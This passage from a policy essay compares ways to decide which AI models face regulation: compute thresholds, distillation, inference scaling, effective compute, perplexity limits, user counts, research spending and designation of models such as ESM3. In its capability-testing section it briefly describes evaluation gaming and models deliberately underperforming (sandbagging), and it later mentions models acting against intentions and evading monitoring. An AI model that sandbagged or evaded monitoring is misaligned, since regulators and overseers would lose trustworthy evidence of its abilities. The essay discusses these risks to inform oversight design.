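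But counting all the compute does not restore the link between compute and ability. OpenAI's o3 continued the pattern seen in o1. Its pre-training loss, 0.902, was almost the same as GPT-4o's, but with new training methods and longer reasoning it scored 149 on Anthropic's capability index, 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better base model, with a loss of 0.876, and its own post-training, but it scored only 137, ten points above GPT-4o. 机器之心, which reports these figures, gives a similar example from Anthropic. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, yet their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5 in about eight months.

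Whether a 22-point gain amounts to "several generations" depends on how one defines a generation. It is about twice the gain from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, so the expectation was at least too cautious. Post-training does not account for all of the 22-point gain, because some of it comes from o3's use of more inference compute.

Results from other companies support the same conclusion. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Among those with equally good base models, scores on a general capability index improved over time 52% as fast as scores for the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). About half of the progress therefore came from outside pre-training. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

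### How small models inherit ability

Distillation also lets a developer avoid most of the compute used in reinforcement learning, because the small "student" model doesn't have to repeat the long search by which the large "teacher" model found a good method. The teacher can write out every step of its reasoning, whereas ordinary text often gives only a conclusion, and the developer can discard the wrong answers. If the developer has full access to the teacher, the student can also learn the probability the teacher gave to each possible next token, which carries more information than the chosen token alone.

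DeepSeek demonstrated this when it released R1 in January 2025. It collected about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning written by R1, and fine-tuned several smaller models on them. One was Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The fine-tuned model solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult American mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead applied large-scale reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5-32B, the model solved only 47%.

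Assuming the distillation examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one training pass through them took 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9), or about 8 × 10^20 operations. Alibaba had pre-trained the model on 18 trillion tokens, which took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations. Distillation therefore added around 0.02% to the training compute and moved the model much closer to R1's level in mathematics.

A regulator can deal with this by adding the teacher's compute to the student's, as the Commission's guidelines do for a developer's own variants. That is harder when the teacher belongs to someone else. A company that buys answers from a competitor's model usually does not know how much compute was used to train it, since most leading developers keep the number secret. But distillation requires a strong teacher, which someone must first train, and a threshold can still cover that model. Later models that copy its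 abilities may fall below the threshold.

### Computation in use

A finished model can also do better without further training if it reasons at length before answering, or attempts a problem many times and keeps the best result. A model with 100 billion active parameters, meaning those it uses for each token, performs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token. An answer of 100,000 tokens therefore takes 2 × 10^16 operations, and a hundred attempts take 2 × 10^18. These operations don't count as training compute, and they are very few compared with training, since someone could tackle five million problems this way before using 10^25 operations.

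Repeated attempts can make a model much more likely to solve a problem. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. This only helps if the user can recognise the right answer, for example by running a program or checking a proof. Hacking often meets this condition, because an attacker can see whether the attack has worked.

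The First Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (October 2025) attributed recent advances mainly to training models to reason step by step and to extra inference compute, rather than to larger models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models. In a hypothetical example from *Beyond Training*, a capability that takes 10^26 training operations when a model answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 if the model can reason longer or sample repeatedly. The training compute required would then fall from the American threshold to a tenth of the European one.

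The same paper describes existing thresholds as not covering inference, which is slightly too strong, because the EU counts compute used to generate synthetic training data. A developer that ran the hundred attempts above on a million problems and trained its next model on the best answers would have to count 2 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of the EU's threshold. It would count none of those operations if customers ran the same model on the same problems for their own use.

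In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that governing AI through training thresholds could break down if developers mainly scale up inference for customers. The effects are harder to predict if they use inference to produce better training data. A developer could then repeatedly train a model on its own best work, so that it learned to do in one attempt what used to take many.

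Defenders of thresholds can reply that extra inference helps most when the model is already strong. The arithmetic of repeated attempts supports this. A model that solves a problem on 5% of attempts has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. A weaker model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has only a 1% chance. That model would need 10,000 attempts to reach 63%, and if it cannot solve the problem at all, more attempts won't help. A threshold that catches the strongest models would therefore also catch the ones that benefit most from extra inference.

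Some evidence from real models is consistent with this reply. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers suggested in December 2026 that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. This might explain why OpenAI's loss suddenly fell faster while broad capability scores did not improve any faster. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* also argues against attributing most of the progress to inference. One reader proposed checking whether the cost of inference doubles faster than the length of the tasks that models can complete. If it does not, models are mostly doing longer jobs at a similar price per hour of work.

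The reply is sound, but it shows only that a strong model matters, not that a large training run does. Reinforcement learning teaches models to use long reasoning well, and distillation can pass some of that skill to a small model with little compute. Training compute already understates such a model's ability, and extra inference can then multiply that ability.

Inference compute also complicates the evaluation that is supposed to follow when a model crosses a threshold. In the earlier example, an evaluator who allowed one attempt would record a success rate of 1%, while an attacker who paid for a hundred attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The evaluator must therefore estimate how much inference compute a determined user could afford, and that amount may rise after the test as prices fall.

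## What could replace or supplement a compute threshold?

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler rated training compute against ten other measures that a regulator might use. The table gives their ratings for the main candidates. "Cost" reverses their rating for ease of measurement, and "ease of gaming" reverses their rating for difficulty of circumvention. They did not rate research spending, so its ratings in the last row are a rough judgement on the same scale.

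| Measure | Tracks risk | Known before training | Cost | Ease of gaming | Outsiders can verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | Yes | Low | Low | High |
| Pre-training loss (perplexity) | Medium to high | No | Low to medium | Low | Medium |
| Capability evaluations | Medium to high | No | Medium | Medium to high | Medium |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | No | Medium | Medium | Medium |
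| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | No | Low | Low | Medium |
| Risk estimates | High | Yes | High | Medium | Medium |
| Developer's AI research spending | Low to medium | Yes | Medium | Medium | Medium |

Heim and Koessler call this a first-pass ranking, and they made it in 2024 while arguing for compute. It is still plausible that measures closer to actual harm usually take more work or arrive later. Risk estimates, which cover how likely and how severe a harm is, would be ideal. But there is little historical data on AI disasters and a huge number of possible scenarios, so Heim and Koessler would use them only to inform decisions about models that an easier test has already picked out.

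### Thresholds that move

A legislature can write a number into law and let a regulator revise it, as the EU did, or it can write a formula that produces a new number as the industry changes. Hooker proposes a formula that would score models on an index of several measures and give extra scrutiny to the top 5 to 10 percent. The share of models under extra scrutiny would stay the same however fast models improve, and a developer that keeps its compute low could still score highly on the other measures.

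A problem with a percentile threshold is that the number of models it covers depends on which models the regulator ranks. The top 10% of 100 commercial models is ten models. If the regulator ranks every fine-tuned variant that someone uploads, the top 10% could be thousands, many of them near-copies of one another. A percentile also selects the same share of models every year, regardless of how many are dangerous. And if the index includes test results, nobody can calculate a model's score before the model exists.

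A simpler formula would set the threshold a factor of ten below the largest training run so far. If that run took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. This keeps the list of covered models short, but it lets one company's decision change other developers' duties. If a developer then completed a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10^26, and models between the old and new thresholds would no longer be covered, even though they were no safer than before. The regulator would also have to know the size of the largest run, which developers usually keep secret.

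Kumar and Manning forecast how many publicly released models each kind of threshold would capture. They projected that the compute used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go to training released models, and split that share among models of different sizes in the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023.

| Threshold | Count in April 2025 | Median forecast | 90% interval |
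|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 in total by the end of 2028 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 in total by the end of 2028 | 45–148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | – | 14–16 a year, 2025–2028 | 6–35 a year |

The fixed thresholds look much worse than the relative one partly because their figures are running totals. Fifteen models a year for four years would add up to 60, not far below 81. More importantly, the relative threshold captures roughly the same number of new models each year, while the fixed thresholds capture a growing number.

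The April 2025 count is 20 months old and relies on outside estimates of training compute. If public estimates are too high for other companies as well as for Anthropic, fewer models have passed 10^26 than the forecast implies. But the database behind the forecast includes only notable models, so it probably misses some, especially those well below the frontier. The forecasts also don't directly measure how many models a law would cover. The EU, for example, does not regulate a model that a company offers only in China.

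A regulator can evaluate only so many models. Largely for this reason, Alexander Erben, Max Negele, Heim and Jaime Sevilla recommended in a 2025 study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre that the EU raise its threshold to 10^26 FLOP. The study is also titled *Training Compute Thresholds* and does not represent the Commission's position. Their projections of how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP at dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, too wide a spread for the regulator to plan its staffing around. They wanted the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and argued that 10^25 FLOP would also catch older models that probably posed no systemic risk.

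They also recommended reviewing the threshold twice a year, based on how many models it captured, how much more capable recent models had become, and how quickly training was becoming more efficient. The compute of the largest runs was growing four- to five-fold a year, so a threshold meant to last six months would have to allow for that compute to roughly double.

Erben and colleagues also discuss automatic formulas, but lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body. With a formula, developers could not be sure which rules would apply when a run finished, and leading companies might time their disclosures to influence the threshold. A formula tied to the largest run would also not account for gains in efficiency. A permanent body could build expertise and publish its expected range for the threshold, although companies would still face some uncertainty.

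They said the plan could fail if companies kept reusing the same base models and improving them with little compute after pre-training, or if efficiency improved faster than training runs grew. In 2025 they saw no sign of the first and considered the second more pressing. By December 2026 there was evidence of both. The higher threshold would have missed most of Anthropic's models from that year, so the recommendation to review the threshold often has held up better than the threshold itself.

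### Testing what a model can do

A rule could instead apply to any model that shows a dangerous ability in testing, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. This would cover a small distilled model that a compute threshold misses and exempt a large but harmless one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls thresholds based on risk evaluations promising for this reason, but it leaves open which evaluations are trustworthy enough.

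Tests of a finished model come too late to trigger duties that should apply during training, which usually takes two to six months for a large model. Developers can test a partly trained model or forecast the final results, but Heim and Koessler considered such forecasts highly unreliable.

Tests are also better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. Small changes in the wording of a question can change the result a lot, so a failure may only mean that the evaluator worded the question poorly. If a low score exempts a company from regulation, the company has a reason not to try hard to get a high one. It can choose favourable tests or train the model to do badly on them. A model might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. The version that evaluators test may also differ from the one that customers use.

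A regulator can make gaming harder by using many tests. Erben and colleagues discuss combining benchmark results through principal component analysis, a statistical method that condenses many related scores into a few. A company would then have to lower its results across all the tests, which is more conspicuous than failing one. But a general score can hide a specialised danger, so regulators would still need separate tests for biology and hacking.

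These problems are much less serious in Heim and Koessler's two-step scheme, where compute determines which models need testing. A company cannot escape scrutiny by doing badly on the tests, although it may still escape some safeguards. Test results can also help to check the compute figures. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This would flag companies with very efficient methods as well as those that underreport their compute, but a regulator would want to know about both.

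### Adjusting compute for better methods

Effective compute is an attempt to correct the count for progress in training methods. It is the amount of compute that an older method would have needed to reach the same performance. If methods have improved by a factor g each year for t years, then

E = C × g^t

where C is the compute actually used and E is the effective compute. Take a model trained in December 2026 with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, measured against the methods of December 2023. If g is 3, its effective compute is 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP. If g is 6, it is 1.1 × 10^28, eight times as much. A threshold in these units would not need lowering every year to stay at the same level of performance, but two competent analysts could disagree about which side of it a model was on.

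They would also have to agree on what "the same performance" means. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same effective compute when performance is measured by pre-training loss, but o1 has much more when it is measured by a test of general ability. The result also depends on when a model is measured, because improvements after pre-training can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, according to estimates that Heim and Koessler cite.

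They compare a good measure of effective compute to GDP per capita, except that it would need an agreed basket of benchmarks instead of a basket of goods. They advise regulators not to use effective compute until such a measure exists. Companies can already use it internally, for instance to decide when to pause a training run and test the model. Effective compute is harder for outsiders to verify than raw compute, and publishing the figures could reveal how far a company's research has progressed.

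### Perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another measure that takes account of better methods. Perplexity is another way to express a model's loss. If the model gave probability p_i to the token that actually came next at position i, then over n tokens

L = −(1/n) × Σ ln p_i, and perplexity = e^L

where L is the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. On OpenAI's own code, loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, a perplexity of 2.7. Models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1, according to The Rupture Brief.

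Pachocki's purpose differed from that of the EU or California. As Kaplan describes the plan, each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A law could also use a loss figure only to select models for evaluation.

Loss is an attractive measure because it reflects better training methods as well as larger training runs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who is unsure that perplexity is the right measure but thinks it is much better than compute alone, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency. Mowshowitz considers it a good candidate for one of several measures.

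Kaplan replied in December with three objections, according to *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技. The first is that pre-training loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds, so a limit based on it could have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through the more capable o3.

He also objects that companies could game the measure. A company might change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. This objection contradicts Heim and Koessler's 2024 judgement that loss is hard to circumvent. Their judgement made sense when developers were only trying to lower the loss and had no reason to report a bad one, but a legal limit would give them a reason. A company could, for example, leave most computer code out of pre-training, report a poor loss on code, and teach the model to program later.

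Kaplan's third concern is that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of reinforcement learning environments, or practice tasks, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. This objection is much stronger against a cap than against a filter, because a company gains more by avoiding a ban than by avoiding an evaluation.

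If Ivanov's results for open models also hold for the leading closed ones, capping perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. His estimate is nearly the same whether he measures perplexity on code, web text or a mixture. This gives some hope that a shared standard could replace the companies' separate tests, although an outside body would have to keep the common text secret and run the test itself.

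Kaplan would still track the measure, along with a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These additions answer his first objection, but they bring back the difficulties of capability testing.

### Users, money and the companies themselves

Some harms depend more on how many people rely on a model than on how capable it is. The damage from bad medical advice, for example, depends largely on how many people use the model. Under Annex XIII of the EU Act, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the internal market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the Union. Heim and Koessler suggest combining user numbers with training compute, so that regulators catch both the most widely used models and the most capable ones.

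User numbers cannot replace compute because they are unknown before release, and the developer of a model that anyone can download may never learn them. They are also a poor measure of dangers that arise inside the company. An unreleased model that runs a developer's own research has no outside users, but a thief could still steal it.

Lawmakers have also considered thresholds based on the cost of training a model, as in California's vetoed SB 1047. A sum in dollars is easier to grasp than 10^26 operations, but it buys more compute as chips improve. Erben and colleagues estimate that the price of computation falls about 1.35-fold a year, so after three years the same budget buys roughly two and a half times as much. It is also unclear whether the cost should include salaries and failed experiments. Erben and colleagues conclude that a cost threshold is feasible but has little advantage over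 counting operations.

In 2025, Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, proposed the larger change of regulating the companies that develop the most powerful AI, using a measure such as annual spending on AI research to decide which ones are covered. The evidence from 2026 makes this more attractive, because a company's total research effort may now indicate risk better than the size of any single training run. Some duties also fit a company better than a model. Security has to protect all of a company's models and research, and whistleblowers need protection whichever project they raise concerns about.

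The California Report finds generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable" in the current AI industry. Small companies can build influential and potentially risky models, as DeepSeek did, and even OpenAI and Anthropic may look small by conventional measures such as headcount. A threshold based only on size could also cover a large bank that is just trying out AI.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The report warns against customary measures of company size that ignore how the AI industry differs from others. Spending on AI research is a more specific measure, so it would cover a small but well-funded laboratory and leave out the bank. Like training compute, it would still miss a developer that matched the leaders while spending little. California's SB 53 also leaves out the bank, because its revenue test applies only to companies that have trained a model above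 the compute threshold.

The California Report recommends choosing among these measures according to the purpose of the rule. If legislators want to spare start-ups, they can use company size, and if they fear misuse of a particular ability, they can test for it. They should then consider when the measure can be known, how easily people can agree on it, and whether outsiders can check it. The report cites an earlier AI law in New York that let companies decide whether they were covered, and many concluded that they were not. It recommends using training compute, if at all, as an initial filter. It also recommends that governments be able to replace a measure, because revising the threshold does not help when the measure itself stops working.

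### Designating models one at a time

A regulator can also designate individual models based on evidence, without using a general formula. In their reply to Hooker, Erben and colleagues argue that the EU need not lower its threshold when smaller models become dangerous, because the Commission can designate those models under Article 51(1)(b).

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines whether that would work for a biological model. ESM3 is a family of protein models from the company EvolutionaryScale. A user can specify part of a protein's sequence, shape or function, and the model fills in the rest. This could help researchers design medicines, and might help someone design a weapon. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including design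 and weaponisation. They acknowledge that these ratings are subjective and untested, and that other researchers doubt whether today's biological tools add much danger.

The model's reported training compute is 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, about a ninth of the systemic-risk threshold. This figure is attributed to the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters and which anyone can download, but that appears to be a mistake. At six operations per parameter per token, training that version on the reported 771 billion tokens would take only 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The larger figure fits much better with the 98-billion-parameter version, which is available only through the company's filtered service. The downloadable version is therefore probably below even the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission uses to identify general-purpose models.

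The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk only if the model is general-purpose, whatever its training compute. Article 3(63) requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks, but does not specify whether many tasks within biology are enough. One recital supports including ESM3, because it treats models with at least a billion parameters and large-scale training as general. But the Commission's guidelines use the ability to generate language as a criterion, apparently meaning human language, and they exclude models that only simulate physical systems. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present.

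One proposal is for the Commission to read "generality" more broadly and then designate ESM3 as a general-purpose model with systemic risk. Annex XIII offers some support because it lists biological sequences as a type of input to consider, but it could be referring to language models that also handle such sequences. The Commission would also have to show that ESM3's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models, an awkward comparison because ESM3 cannot write sentences.

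Qureshi and colleagues would prefer the Commission to revise its guidelines as well, which it can do on its own because they are not binding. Legislators could amend the Act so that a specialised model can count as having systemic risk without being general-purpose, but that would take much longer. Export controls or a separate biotechnology law might also cover such models.

Designation lets officials weigh evidence that can't be reduced to a single number, but someone has to notice the model, assemble the case and defend it against the company's lawyers. Designation also works poorly after an open release, because the Commission could still impose duties on EvolutionaryScale but could not recall the copies of ESM3 that people have already downloaded.
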